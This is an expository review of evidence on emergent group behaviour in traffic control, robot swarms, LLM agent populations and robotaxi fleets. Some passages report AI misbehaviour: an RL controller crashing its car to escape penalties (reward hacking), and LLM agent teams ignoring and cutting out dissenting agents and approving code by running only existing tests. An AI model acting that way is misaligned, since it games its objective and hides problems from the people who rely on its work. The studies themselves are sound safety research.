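Several of the same researchers later formed the CIRCLES consortium, which tested the idea on Interstate 24 near Nashville in November 2022. *Traffic Control via Connected and Automated Vehicles* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes a fleet of 100 cars of three makes, driving among ordinary traffic. A central computer combined reports from the fleet with commercial traffic data, which arrived about three minutes late, and sent each car a target speed. Software in each car then adjusted the cruise control, using the target and any data available from the car's own sensors. Newly installed instruments along four miles of the road recorded the path of every vehicle, including those outside the experiment.

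The team trained some of its controllers by reinforcement learning, in which software tries out actions in simulation and learns from a numerical reward. *Reinforcement Learning Based Oscillation Dampening* (2024) describes an early version that was rewarded only for saving energy in the controlled car. Most controllers trained this way made fuel economy worse, and even those that saved energy for their own car did not reduce consumption across the traffic. The next version's reward counted the energy use of the controlled car and the 24 human-driven cars behind it. In simulation, this version improved fuel economy by 20% for the whole group and 27% for the controlled car. The researchers also changed other things, such as how far ahead the controller planned, so the new reward may not explain all of the gain.

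The best behaviour also depended on traffic conditions. In simulations where 4% of the cars were controlled, a controller designed for low speeds improved fuel economy by up to 23% when a stop-and-go wave was passing, but in free-flowing traffic it cut the average speed by more than a quarter. The team therefore used it only below 60 miles an hour and switched to a second controller above that speed.

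*Traffic smoothing using explicit local controllers* (Hayat, Alanqary and colleagues, 2023) found that on the motorway, a single car driving differently in one of four lanes made the traffic's speed more even. The researchers measured this effect directly from recordings of all the surrounding vehicles. For the learned controllers, *Scaling Up Reinforcement Learning for Traffic Smoothing* (2025), a summary of a post by the Berkeley researchers, reports energy savings of 15–20% around the controlled cars. *Design, Preparation, and Execution of the 100-AV Field Test*, one of the consortium's latest journal articles (February 2025), explains how other teams could run experiments of this size in live traffic.

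These results are more relevant to real roads than those of the ring tests, but their causes are harder to identify. Nobody can rerun the same rush hour without the controlled cars. The system was also designed to let the team choose each day's controller using data from a test that had ended less than 24 hours earlier, so the experiment did not apply one fixed treatment. The main measures were smooth traffic and energy use. Less braking may well mean fewer crashes, but the test was too short to show it.

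The ring and motorway experiments are encouraging for safety cases because the researchers specified and measured a collective behaviour. An engineer could do the same for a claim such as "the fleet does not make stop-and-go waves worse". The evidence would have to come from groups of vehicles in several traffic conditions, and it might no longer apply if the number of controlled cars or the habits of other drivers changed.

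### Effects chosen in advance

A group test also needs enough vehicles. If Tadaki and colleagues had stopped at 25 cars, they would have seen nothing wrong. They knew to add more because traffic theory already predicted a threshold. An engineer looking for an unknown effect has no such prediction, and a fleet of 1,000 vehicles might cross a threshold that no affordable experiment could reach.

Researchers designed the ring and cruise-control tests to reveal an effect they could already describe. The tests had no junctions or lane changes, and the cars had no shared service to overload. Repeating the seven-car test any number of times would not have produced the backlog of requests in the invented robotaxi fleet. Stern and colleagues point out that on a multi-lane road, a large gap in front of a controlled car may tempt others to move into it, which can set off new waves.

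Experiments can still reveal unexpected behavior close to what they measure. The last car in the American line slowed much more than the model had predicted. In the CIRCLES simulations, the first learned controller crashed its car because crashing avoided further penalties, so the team changed the reward.

Research on string stability has mostly concerned speed and distance along the road. In *Lateral String Stability for Vehicle Platoons*, Li, Darbha and Zhou (2026) examine whether steering errors also grow from one vehicle to the next, a question they call underexplored. A line of cars could pass every speed test described here while its last vehicles drifted out of their lane. The problem matters more as vehicles rely on their own sensors instead of detailed maps, because in a tight line the vehicle ahead blocks much of the view. The paper formally defines lateral string stability and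 proposes two controllers to achieve it.

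## Experiments with robot swarms and groups of AI agents

Robot swarms rely on emergent behaviour to do useful work, whereas traffic waves are an unwanted side effect of driving. Each robot follows simple rules, and the swarm's behaviour arises from the robots' interactions with one another and their surroundings. An engineer who wants to show that a swarm is safe therefore has to make claims about the group from the start.

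### Writing requirements for a swarm

*AERoS* (Abeywickrama, Lee and colleagues, 2023) adapts AMLAS, the York method for machine-learning components, to robot swarms. It keeps the six stages of AMLAS but replaces the learned model with an algorithm for emergent behaviour. Engineers set the scope of the safety case, write safety requirements for the swarm, and specify what the robots can sense and how to test them. They then design the rules for individual robots, verify the resulting group behaviour, and put the swarm into service. Each stage adds a part to the safety argument, and engineers can return to an earlier stage if they find a problem.

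The example is a cloakroom at events for 50 to 10,000 people, where robots collect, store and return boxes of jackets. Several requirements apply only to the group as a whole. At any given time, fewer than 10% of the robots may be stationary (not having moved for more than ten seconds) outside the delivery site, and fewer than five may be asking a trained human to intervene. The invented robotaxi service had no claim limiting how many vehicles could ask for help at once, and such a claim would have drawn attention to the backlog.

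A limit on how many robots can ask for help at once still needs a mechanism to enforce it. In the same example, robots can share data only within five metres, so a robot in a large cloakroom may not know that four others are already asking for help. The limit on requests can also conflict with the limit on stationary robots. In a swarm of 20, if the four robots allowed to ask for help at once stand still while they wait, 20% of the swarm is stationary.

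Some requirements would be very hard to verify. For example, the swarm should have fewer than one high-impact collision a day, and that number should rise by less than 0.1% when half the robots have lost half their wheel motors. Detecting such a small change in the rate of such a rare event would take millions of simulated days. A safety engineer reviewed the requirements, and Abeywickrama and colleagues checked all but one of them in a simulation of a small laboratory. But they had not yet worked through the whole process for a real swarm, so *AERoS* is better evidence that engineers can write claims about emergent behaviour than that they can support them.

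### Five robots and a fire exit

Abeywickrama, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Autonomous Robotic Swarms*, tested two rules for the cloakroom. The first barred robots from a red zone in front of the fire exit and allowed no more than one in the amber zone around it. The second was the 10% limit on stationary robots. Five robots had 200 seconds to find three carriers in a room 3.7 metres square and take them to a deposit area.

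The team ran 1,000 trials in a simple simulation and ten in a detailed one that included friction and collisions. They used the results to build mathematical models of the swarm and examined these models with a model checker, a program that searches every possible path through a model for one that breaks a rule. Finally, they ran five trials with real robots, which they tracked with external cameras.

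The swarm broke the fire-exit rule at every level. In the model built from the simple simulation, a robot was in the red zone at 14 of 200 time steps, compared with 46 in the model built from the detailed simulation. The real robots spent even longer in both zones.

| Average time out of 200 seconds | Detailed simulation | Real robots |
|---|---|---|
| A robot in the red zone | 46 s | 73 s |
| One robot in the amber zone | 31 s | 80 s |
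| More than one robot in the amber zone | 11 s | 44 s |

The detailed simulation, which ran the same code as the robots, underestimated every figure. The largest error, a factor of four, was in the figure that depends on two robots being close together. Chance may explain part of the difference, since there were so few trials and the robots' movement was so random. But a safety case based on the simulation's figures would have been too optimistic.

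The agreement between levels is also weaker evidence than it looks, because the mathematical models used averaged data from the simulations and so were not an independent check on them. The team didn't test the limit on stationary robots with real hardware. In a swarm of five, that limit allows no stationary robots, since one robot is 20% of the swarm. Even if the real robots had stayed out of the red zone in all five trials, the data would have been compatible, at 95% confidence, with a violation rate of up to 45%.

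Abeywickrama and colleagues say both rules concern behaviour that nobody could predict from the robots' controllers alone. This is doubtful for the fire exit. The robots wandered at random and had no information about where the exit was. The red zone covers about 11% of the floor, so if five robots moved independently and spread evenly, at least one would be in it for about 91 of the 200 seconds. The measured 73 seconds is not far off, especially since the robots started on the other side of the room. Testing a single robot would have revealed the problem.

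Another finding is more clearly about the group. In the simple simulation, the robots were more often avoiding obstacles, including one another, than searching for carriers or moving them. The team warns that this could lead to livelock, in which every robot keeps moving but no work gets done. Requiring each robot to avoid collisions would not rule this out.

### Agents that settle on a letter

Group experiments are much cheaper with language-model agents, programs that use a large language model to choose their actions. Researchers can make dozens of copies of one model, let them interact and record every choice.

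In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024), agents played a naming game. A program repeatedly picked two agents at random, and each chose a letter from a list without seeing the other's choice. Both gained 100 points if the letters matched and lost 50 if they did not. Each agent's instructions included the results of its last five games but did not mention a larger group. Even so, groups of 24 agents with ten letters to choose from always settled on one letter, and with three of the four models they did so within about 15 rounds. Groups of up to 200 also reached agreement.

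Groups settled on some letters far more often than chance would explain. When the only choices were Q and M, agents with no history chose each about half the time. Llama 3.1 agents, for instance, chose M in 5,079 of 10,000 trials. But all 40 groups of Llama 3.1 agents settled on M, as did all 40 groups of Llama 3 agents and 36 of 40 groups of Llama 2 agents. The result for Claude 3.5 Sonnet is less convincing. Its groups split 26 to 14, and a fair coin would produce a split at least that uneven about 8% of the time.

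The bias comes from how agents respond to their past games. A Llama 3.1 agent that had failed to match its partner twice, first playing M against Q and then Q against M, chose M next 85% of the time. With the letters swapped throughout, it chose Q only 45% of the time. Differences like this made M slightly more common, which led to more matches on M, and so on until every agent used it.

A single agent therefore showed the bias, but only in a test that gave it a history. Even that test could mislead if it stopped too early. After one game, Llama 3.1 agents chose M 48.7% of the time, so a prediction made then would have favored Q as the winner.

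Ashery and colleagues also tested how many committed agents, which always play the other letter, it takes to overturn an existing agreement.

| Model | Group size | Committed agents needed against the favoured letter | Committed agents needed against the other letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 48 | 6 (13%) | 1 (2%) |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 24 | 10 (42%) | 0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 24 | 5 (21%) | 5 (21%) |
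| Llama 2 70B | 24 | 16 (67%) | 11 (46%) |

The zero means that Llama 3.1 groups abandoned the less favoured letter without any outside pressure. The rows are not strictly comparable, because the Llama 3 agents played in larger groups and remembered three games instead of five. For the other models, a change had to happen within 30 rounds to count, so a smaller minority might succeed with more time. Still, the thresholds range from zero to two-thirds of the group, so engineers have no general figure to design around.

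Christopher Barrie and Petter Törnberg objected that data leakage could produce the same results, since a model may have read about games like this one during training. In their *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025), Ashery and colleagues accept that contamination is an important problem in this kind of research but deny that it explains their findings. They had already repeated the experiment with reworded instructions and with random strings in place of letters, and biased agreement still appeared. The dispute matters less for a safety case than for theories of how conventions form, because a group that drifts towards a harmful choice is dangerous whatever the cause.

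*Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (2025) finds that interaction can amplify the agents' own preferences, override them or create new ones, and that the outcome does not change steadily as the group grows. Above a critical size, however, a model that replaces individual agents with averages predicts the outcome well. A test with ten agents may therefore be a poor guide to how a hundred would behave, although the larger group may be easier to predict.

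### Measuring whether a group coordinates

Copies of one model may agree only because each would have given the same answer alone. *When Is Emergent Consensus Real?* (2026) proposes checking for this by measuring how far an agent's stated opinion moves towards a neighbour's. In *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, Riedl (2025) instead looks for statistical signs that a group is more than a collection of individuals.

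In Riedl's game, ten agents each propose a whole number, and the numbers must add up to a hidden target. The agents do not know one another's guesses or the size of the group. They learn only whether the total was too high or too low. If they all react the same way, the total overshoots in one direction and then the other, so they do better if they take different roles.

One of the tests uses mutual information, written I(A; B), which measures how much knowing A reduces uncertainty about B. Let V be the group's total error and Xₖ the guess of agent k. The test calculates:

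S = I(V now; V next) − Σ I(Xₖ now; V next)

A positive S means that the group's current error gives more information about its next error than the agents' guesses do when their separate contributions are added up. This extra information is called synergy. The two computer modules are an extreme case, since their published bits revealed a secret only when someone compared them. The test can miss synergy because it subtracts information that several agents share more than once. Riedl therefore also tested pairs and triplets of agents, and compared the results with data shuffled to destroy any real coordination.

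Riedl ran 200 groups of GPT-4.1 agents under each of three sets of instructions. The first contained only the rules, the second also gave each agent a personality, and the third added advice to think about what the others might do. Tests that pooled data from many groups found synergy under all three sets. Triplets of agents reliably carried information about the group's next error only under the third set. Groups given that set coordinated better by this measure, but success rates did not differ significantly between the three sets.

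The method is also weak as a test of any particular group. Only about 3.5% of individual groups passed the usual 5% significance threshold on the test above, which is no more than chance would produce. The strong evidence comes from combining hundreds of groups, which a company with one group of agents could seldom do. A positive result would also show only that the agents' behaviour is linked, not whether the link is dangerous. It might still be a useful warning that a safety case has wrongly treated the agents as independent.

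### The same model alone and in a group

Two studies from 2026 more directly compare the safety of one agent's behaviour with that of a group. *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compares a single agent with a team built from the same model on the same tasks. Ten tasks asked for consultancy proposals in situations based on real enforcement actions by American regulators, such as increasing a bank's profits from loans. Two asked for software, one to recommend news articles and the other to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis. A language model scored each consultancy proposal on business value and on how well it followed the published principles that Anthropic uses to train its Claude models. Most of the researchers work for Anthropic.

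With Claude Opus 4.1, teams of agents did better than single agents on business goals but worse on ethics. In the consultancy tasks, single agents scored 2.92 points higher on a seven-point ethics scale. This was partly because they refused more often, but the gap was still 2.27 points with refusals excluded. People who rated 74 proposals without knowing whether a team or a single agent had written them also rated the single agents' work higher, at 0.72 versus 0.38 on a scale from 0 to 1.

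Shen and colleagues read the agents' messages to find out why. Agents with narrow assignments, such as a financial forecast, often did not consider ethics. Some agents raised concerns, but other agents ignored their emails and then stopped writing to them. In the software teams, reviewers tended to run the existing tests and approve the work, and adding more review did not close the gap.

With Claude Opus 4.5, a newer model, the gap in ethics scores between single agents and teams, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.48 to 0.05 for consultancy and from 0.15 to 0.01 for the sepsis task, but stayed at 0.14 for news recommendations. The two GPT models showed no general gap, though GPT-4.1 scored poorly both alone and in teams. A better model can therefore make a better team, but the developers of Opus 4.5 could not have known on which tasks without testing teams.

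It is less clear how much of the gap comes from interaction. Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026) warn in *SoK*, a review of 197 works on the security of such systems, that it is easy to mistake a multi-agent setting for evidence of a truly multi-agent effect. A lone agent asked only for a financial forecast might also ignore ethics, and testing one agent with that assignment would then reveal the problem. But an agent can cut a dissenting colleague out of the emails only when it works in a group.

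The second study, De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, covered nine models and 100 pairs of opposing opinions, from immigration policy to cats and dogs. In a group of 50, one agent at a time saw a list of everyone else's opinions and chose its own. For almost every model and topic, one formula described the probability of choosing the first opinion:

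P(m) = ½(1 + tanh[β(m + h)])

Here m is the balance of opinion in the group, from −1 to 1, β is how strongly the agent tends to follow the majority, and h is the agent's own bias. Physicists use the same formula for magnets. If β is greater than 1 and the bias is small enough, a group that starts with a large majority for the opinion its members favour less will keep that majority for a very long time.

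If β is 2, the group can get stuck only when the bias is below about 0.27. An agent with a bias of 0.2 chooses its favoured opinion 69% of the time when the others are evenly split. Yet under the formula, a group of 50 such agents can remain at about 47 to 3 against that opinion. With a bias of 0.3, the 69% rises only to 77%, but the group always recovers. Someone who tested single agents could easily see little difference between the two percentages.

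More than 60% of the opinion pairs could trap groups of Gemma 3 27B agents. The share was about 60% for the Gemini model in the study and 30% for the ChatGPT model. Simulations that started from the less favoured side agreed well with the predicted boundary. In one experiment with Gemma, De Marzo and colleagues added 35 stubborn agents to a group of 50, and the group kept its new opinion after the stubborn agents were removed. On renewable energy, even 225 stubborn agents had no lasting effect.

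De Marzo and colleagues call the trapped state "misaligned", meaning only that the group holds the opposite of the opinion it would reach if it started evenly split. This hardly counts as a safety failure when the topic is cats and dogs, or for many of the political questions. But the study does show that a temporary disturbance can have a lasting effect on a group whose members have no memory.

### What carries over to deployed systems

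These experiments show that agents that each pass a test alone can fail it as a group, so passing alone does not establish that a group is safe. Simple tasks are enough to support this conclusion. The specific numbers generalize much less well, because they changed with the model and the topic, and even the order of the agents can matter. *Position* (2026) reports that rearranging the same Llama 3B agents in a chain changed the share of approvals by up to 59 percentage points. Evidence about a group may therefore no longer apply after a company updates the model or changes who reports to whom.

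Most of the agents were copies of one model, as they can be in real deployments. A robotaxi fleet may run the same software in every vehicle, and many businesses build their agents on the same few models. The experiments are less representative of a city street or an open online market, where systems from different developers meet. It is also impossible to record every choice made in those settings. Even in the small robot laboratory, the cameras provided usable position data only 79% to 90% of the time, partly because robots disappeared from view under the carriers.

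One promising approach is to test single agents with the inputs that a group would give them. De Marzo and colleagues could predict when groups would get stuck because they had measured how one agent responds to every balance of opinion. This is like limiting each car's gain instead of checking only that the car is stable. But the approach doesn't always work. In *Aligned Alone, Misaligned Together* (Magistrali and Shani, 2026), groups of 12 agents decided whether to dismiss security alerts. A lone agent's probability of dismissal differed by only 0.043 between two alerts, but in groups the difference was 0.28, in the opposite direction. Testing a single agent with invented histories overestimated the group's dismissal rate for one of these alerts by 0.18.

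Records of the group's ordinary behaviour worked much better. From these, Magistrali and Shani predicted how often the other agents would dismiss that alert after two, four or five of the 12 had been replaced by agents that always dismissed it. The predictions were within 0.008 of the results. When the disruptive agents left, the groups drifted back towards their earlier behaviour, unlike the trapped groups in De Marzo and colleagues' study. The two results may be compatible, because Magistrali and Shani used Llama 3.1 8B, and groups of that model did not get trapped in De Marzo and colleagues' main example either.

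The method works only if ordinary operation includes the conditions that matter in an attack. The security task met this requirement because chance alone gave agents every mix of recent decisions, from zero to five dismissals out of five. The response records of the hypothetical robotaxi fleet would not meet it.

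## Models and simulations of tipping points in fleets

Researchers cannot black out a city to test how 1,000 robotaxis respond, so evidence about tipping points in fleets comes mostly from models. Burton and colleagues warn that a tipping point can carry a system into an unsafe state. Two such thresholds are simple enough to calculate: the point at which a fleet overwhelms the remote staff its vehicles share, and the point at which stopped vehicles split a road network into disconnected parts.

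### When shared help runs out

If the operator of the invented fleet doubles its remote staff to ten assistants and halves the time per request to 30 seconds, the assistants can answer 1,200 requests an hour, four times as many as before. With 1,000 vehicles on the road, that is 1.2 requests per vehicle-hour.

Call centres estimate waiting times with the Erlang C formula, which Goodall (2024), in *Large-Area Emergency Lockdowns with Automated Driving Systems*, applies to remote driving. Let N be the number of assistants, and let A be the requests arriving per hour divided by the number one assistant can answer, here 120. The probability that a request has to wait is:

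P = X / (1 + A + A²/2! + … + A^(N−1)/(N−1)! + X), where X = (A^N / N!) · N/(N − A)

The average wait is P × 30 seconds / (N − A). As A approaches N, the divisor approaches zero and the wait rises sharply.

| Requests per vehicle-hour | Requests per hour | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 500 | 0.06 seconds |
| 1.0 | 1,000 | 9 seconds |
| 1.15 | 1,150 | 1 minute |
| 1.19 | 1,190 | 6 minutes |
| Above 1.2 | Above 1,200 | Grows without limit |

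Doubling the request rate from 0.5 to 1.0 per vehicle-hour adds nine seconds to the wait, but raising it from 1.15 to 1.19 adds nearly five minutes. At 5 requests per vehicle-hour, 5,000 requests arrive in the first hour and the assistants answer 1,200, so the newest of the remaining 3,800 will wait more than three hours.

The backlog of 3,800 requests from 1,000 vehicles is nearly four pending requests per vehicle, which could happen if vehicles keep sending new requests while the old ones wait. If each vehicle instead stops after sending one request and waits, as in the original example, the queue levels off at about 760 vehicles, each waiting about 38 minutes, while the other 240 or so keep driving.

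The formula also assumes that requests arrive independently. Goodall supposes that an automated vehicle needs help once every 397 hours, the rate at which Waymo's test cars disengaged in California in 2018, and that each case takes five minutes. About 19,000 remote operators could then support all driving in the United States. But if something stopped every vehicle on Boston's roads at once, there would be 147,000 requests, nearly eight for every operator in the country.

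Daw, Hampshire and Pender (2019), in *Beyond Safety Drivers*, model remote support for autonomous vehicles when requests can arrive in large batches. In their example, software simulates many possible futures for one uncertain vehicle and sends each to a person, so a single vehicle creates many tasks. They calculate the staff needed to keep the chance of overload low, and find remote support substantially more efficient than a safety driver in every car. The same mathematics could describe a power cut in which many vehicles request help at once, but someone would have to estimate the size and frequency of such batches.

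*An Agent-Based Discrete Event Simulation of Teleoperated Driving in Freight Transport Operations* (2023) simulates freight vehicles that people drive remotely. With 0.6 operators per vehicle there was almost no delay, but losses rose steeply below that ratio.

Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) gives two of the numbers needed in a calculation for a real fleet: about 70 remote assistance agents on duty worldwide and 3,000 vehicles. If a request took 30 seconds, the limit would be 2.8 requests per vehicle-hour. But how often vehicles request help is not public. For *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), the office of Senator Edward J. Markey asked seven American companies how often their staff intervene. All seven declined to answer, so outsiders can't tell how close any of these fleets is to its limit.

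### Feedback that outlasts its cause

A stopped robotaxi can block another, which then also requests help. Suppose every four requests, including the extra ones, lead to one more on average. Then 900 original requests become 900 × (1 + ¼ + 1/16 + …) = 1,200, and the threshold falls from 1.2 requests per vehicle-hour to 0.9.

A vehicle that waits longer probably blocks more traffic, which makes matters worse. Let S be the number of stopped vehicles. Suppose that each driving vehicle sends r requests an hour for ordinary reasons, plus 0.004 for every stopped vehicle. The fleet then sends:

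requests per hour = (1,000 − S)(r + 0.004·S)

When r is 0.5, about four vehicles are stopped at any time. The assistants can keep up as long as fewer than about 310 are stopped. Beyond that number, requests arrive faster than the assistants can handle them, and the queue grows until about 566 vehicles are stopped.

If a power cut raises r to 5, the fleet passes 310 stopped vehicles in just over five minutes. The queue clears after a two-minute cut, but a ten-minute cut leaves more than half the fleet stopped, and the number stays above half even though r is back at 0.5 and every vehicle and assistant is working as well as before. The fleet would recover by itself only if r fell below about 0.38, but adding an eleventh assistant could clear the jam in four or five hours.

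Software engineers call this pattern a metastable failure, in which the effect of a temporary failure persists after its cause has gone. *Formal Analysis of Metastable Failures in Software Systems* (2025) describes such failures as rare in general but surprisingly common among widely reported cloud outages. *Characterizing Metastable Faults and Failures* (Farahbakhsh, Lu and colleagues, 2026) simulates a server that can handle 35 requests per time step and normally receives 30. The sender repeats any unanswered request every four steps. The system recovers from a small surge, but after a larger one, repeats crowd out new requests and the backlog keeps growing even though new requests have returned to 30 per step.

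Farahbakhsh and colleagues trace the failure to a cycle between parts that are each stabilising on their own. The sender repeats requests to make sure they get through, and the server answers whatever arrives. They prefer to fix this by answering original requests before repeats, which needs no extra capacity. A robotaxi operator might similarly give priority to vehicles that are blocking others.

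### When stopped vehicles divide a city

Percolation theory, from physics, describes how random local connections or blockages join up across a whole system. A street network can lose many streets and stay usable, because drivers go around the blockages. Near a threshold, a few more closures split the network into separate pieces.

Vivek, Yanni and colleagues (2019), in *Cyber-physical risks of hacked Internet-connected vehicles*, apply this to an attack that disables cars at random. They first ask when stopped cars block a single road. A car can't get between two stopped cars in neighbouring lanes if their centres are less than about s = 14 metres apart along the road. For a road of length L with ℓ lanes and ρ stopped cars per kilometre of lane, the probability of a complete blockage is:

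P = 1 − [1 − ((s/L)(2 − s/L))^(ℓ−1)]^((Lρ)^ℓ)

The term (s/L)(2 − s/L) is the probability that two cars placed at random in neighbouring lanes are too close for traffic to pass between them. The outer exponent is the number of ways to choose one stopped car from each lane. With six stopped cars per lane on a one-kilometre road, P is about 64% for two lanes and 15% for three. The formula closely matched the team's traffic simulations and also worked with recorded positions of real cars.

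Vivek and colleagues then randomly blocked streets on a map of Manhattan, each with the probability given by the formula, and checked which junctions were still connected. Up to about 10 stopped cars per kilometre of lane, nearly every junction still had a route to hospitals and fire stations. At about 13, the network broke into pieces of similar size, and access to these services fell sharply. Georgia Tech's *Hackers Could Use Connected Cars to Gridlock Whole Cities* (2019) gives the results as shares of all cars on the road.

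| Traffic | Share of cars stopped | Effect in the Manhattan model | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rush hour | 10% | Emergency vehicles can't get through quickly | Georgia Tech |
| Rush hour | 20% | Nobody can cross the city | Georgia Tech |
| Intermediate | 20% | Emergency vehicles can't get through quickly | Georgia Tech |
| Intermediate | About 30% | The street network breaks up | Vivek and colleagues |

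The shares change with traffic because blockages depend on the number of stopped cars per kilometre. Crowded streets reach a given number with a smaller share of their cars stopped.

Some of the model's simplifications make the city look too fragile. Once any car has stopped, the formula gives every single-lane street a 100% probability of being blocked, including streets with no stopped car on them. Other simplifications make the city look too robust, because the model leaves out traffic that spills from blocked streets into open ones and people who leave their cars and walk in the road. In separate simulations of a Manhattan-like grid, the team saw traffic slow down before the threshold. They had no real event of this size to compare with the city-wide result.

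Stopped robotaxis would probably block individual neighbourhoods long before they divided a city. Vivek and colleagues found that Manhattan as a whole stayed well connected with up to about 2,500 stopped cars, far more than the 566 in the invented fleet. But in one random trial, 2,500 stopped cars blocked over 70% of the roads in the neighbourhood just south of Central Park. The model also scatters cars evenly, whereas robotaxis gather where passengers want them. A safety case should therefore examine the busiest districts separately, since a city-wide average could hide a blocked one.

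### Cascades between networks

Streets also depend on electricity and communications, and those networks depend on each other. *Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks* (Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues, 2009) models two networks in which every node needs one particular node in the other. For instance, a power station and its control computer might need each other. Removing some nodes from one network disables their partners. Any node cut off from the main connected group in its own network then fails too, which disables more partners, and this repeats until no more nodes fail.

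For large random networks whose nodes have k links on average, a main group survives in a single network as long as more than 1/k of the nodes remain. In the coupled pair, the threshold is about 2.455/k. If k is 4, a single network can lose up to 75% of its nodes, but the pair collapses after losing about 39%. The pair also collapses more abruptly, because its main group still contains about 31% of all nodes at the threshold and then disappears, whereas the main group in a single network shrinks gradually to nothing.

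Real networks are less fragile than this in some ways, because batteries and backup links can keep a component working after it loses another that it depends on. The cascade also requires each network to depend on the other. If a power failure darkens traffic lights and stops robotaxis, the damage spreads no further unless the stopped robotaxis affect the power network in turn, for example by delaying a crew on its way to repair a substation. An analysis of power failures that covers only their effects on traffic would miss this feedback.

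### Warning signs

Where engineers can't calculate a threshold, they might hope to see it coming. Scheffer, Bascompte and colleagues (2009), in *Early-warning signals for critical transitions*, describe critical slowing down, in which a system takes longer and longer to recover from small disturbances as it approaches certain kinds of tipping point. In their simplest model, y is the system's distance from its usual state:

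y(next) = α · y(now) + random shock

Here α is the share of a disturbance that remains at the next measurement, and it approaches 1 at the threshold. It also equals the autocorrelation between successive measurements, or how closely each one resembles the last. If the shocks have variance σ², the variance of y is σ²/(1 − α²). When α rises from 0.5 to 0.9, the same shocks produce about four times as much variance. Analysts look for autocorrelation and variance rising together.

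The queue in the invented fleet slows down in this way, if we ignore vehicles blocking one another. The effect of a chance bunch of requests fades in about half a minute at 0.5 requests per vehicle-hour, but takes about two hours to fade at 1.15. An operator who added vehicles month by month without hiring anyone would probably see the swings in the queue grow larger and last longer. In a power cut, however, the request rate jumps from well below the threshold to far above it within minutes, and earlier records would contain nothing unusual.

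Scheffer and colleagues recognise that a sudden outside force can shift a system that is far from a tipping point. *Tipping Points and Cascading Transitions* (2025) links critical slowing down to transitions in which conditions change gradually until the old state becomes unstable. It treats tipping caused by random shocks or rapid change separately.

Yi and Seo (2026), in *Early warning of road icing from antecedent meteorological conditions*, tested the signals on a real road hazard, using minute-by-minute data from 121 South Korean weather stations. They compared the hours before 2,427 cases of icing with ordinary periods. On a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect, rising variance scored 0.488 and rising autocorrelation 0.513. A second set of 127 stations gave almost the same result. The method detected slowing down in artificial data, except when the change was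 very small.

Icing was still predictable. Predictions based on current road temperature and humidity scored 0.839 for icing three hours ahead, and adding recent temperature changes and earlier conditions raised this to 0.885. Yi and Seo conclude that the weather pushes the road into an icy state without first making it less stable. For such hazards, the useful warnings come from monitoring the external cause. A robotaxi operator worried about power cuts might likewise get better warning from the electricity company than from its own queue.

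Other work reports both missed transitions and false alarms. *Critical slowing down in hive temperature does not provide actionable early warnings* (2026) reports that slowing down in hive temperature gave no usable warning of honey bee colony collapse, and cites a case where such signals falsely predicted an abrupt loss of sea ice. *Early Warning Signals Can Vanish or Amplify* (2026) shows that in systems with many variables the usual signals may appear only very close to the threshold. Scheffer and colleagues themselves note that signals can precede thresholds that lead to no catastrophe. For linked systems, *Early warning skill, extrapolation and tipping for accelerating cascades* (2025) finds cases where analysts could foresee the tipping of the first system but not of the second system it disturbed. City traffic could be such a second system when the power grid fails.

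*Critical slowing down for predicting controller induced loss of control in quadrotors* (van Beers, Solanki and colleagues, 2026) reports successful forecasts of loss of control in small drones, made from rotor speeds up to 0.9 seconds ahead. That may be long enough for a drone's controller to react. A simple estimate based on autocorrelation gave too many false alarms, so the method combines several detectors that compare recent readings with normal flight. The study excludes sudden events such as collisions. *Anticipating Tipping Points for Disordered Traffic* (Chattopadhyay and Gupta, 2024) found that similar signals responded to the change from free-flowing to congested traffic, but in simulated data.

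None of these studies covers a fleet that shares remote staff. Such a fleet would also be harder to monitor than a drone. Van Beers and colleagues could check their alarm against flight data from 91 real losses of control, but an operator whose fleet seizes up once in several years would have almost no data for checking one.

### A threshold that does not appear

As Rushby's traffic example showed, a simulation that leaves out one interaction can miss the behaviour that matters. If each vehicle in the invented fleet waits with a single request and blocks nobody, the queue clears in under an hour once the power returns. An engineer could run this model thousands of times, with every length of power cut, and conclude that the fleet always recovers. Once the model also includes stopped vehicles blocking others, it produces a jam that doesn't clear.

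Simulations are therefore better at revealing thresholds than at ruling them out. When a threshold appears, engineers know which interaction to investigate and can check whether it occurs on real streets or comes from a simplification, such as closing every single-lane road in Manhattan. A simulation without a threshold shows only that the modelled interactions did not produce one in the cases run. A safety case can use a simulation to support a limit on the request rate, but claiming that no threshold exists below that limit requires separate evidence that the model includes every interaction that matters.

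A model with the right interactions can still give the wrong answer if its parameters are slightly off. If each stopped vehicle in the invented fleet added 0.0037 requests an hour to every driving vehicle's rate instead of 0.004, the fleet would eventually recover from the ten-minute power cut by itself. The operator could hardly measure such a small difference on an ordinary day, when about four vehicles are stopped at a time.

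## Crash statistics from deployed fleets

Deployed fleets produce a great deal of evidence about driving under ordinary conditions. Most of the useful evidence comes from Waymo, because other American operators publish little or nothing about how far their driverless vehicles travel. This is strong evidence that the individual vehicles are safe.

### Waymo compared with human drivers

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles (437 million kilometres) in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta with nobody in the driver's seat. The company compares the number of crashes they had with the number that average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same places, regardless of who was at fault. The counts in the table are calculated from the differences and percentages that Waymo publishes. The intervals are calculated from those counts,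 on the assumption that the human benchmark is exact.

| Outcome of crash | Waymo | Expected from human drivers | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Death or serious injury | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85–99% |
| Airbag inflation in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79–85% |

Waymo builds the benchmark from state records of distance driven and police-reported crashes. The benchmark includes only passenger vehicles on the kinds of road Waymo's vehicles use, leaving out motorways. Crash rates vary a good deal within a city, so the analysts weight each area by its share of Waymo's driving. They cannot adjust for time of day, because the human mileage figures are annual averages.

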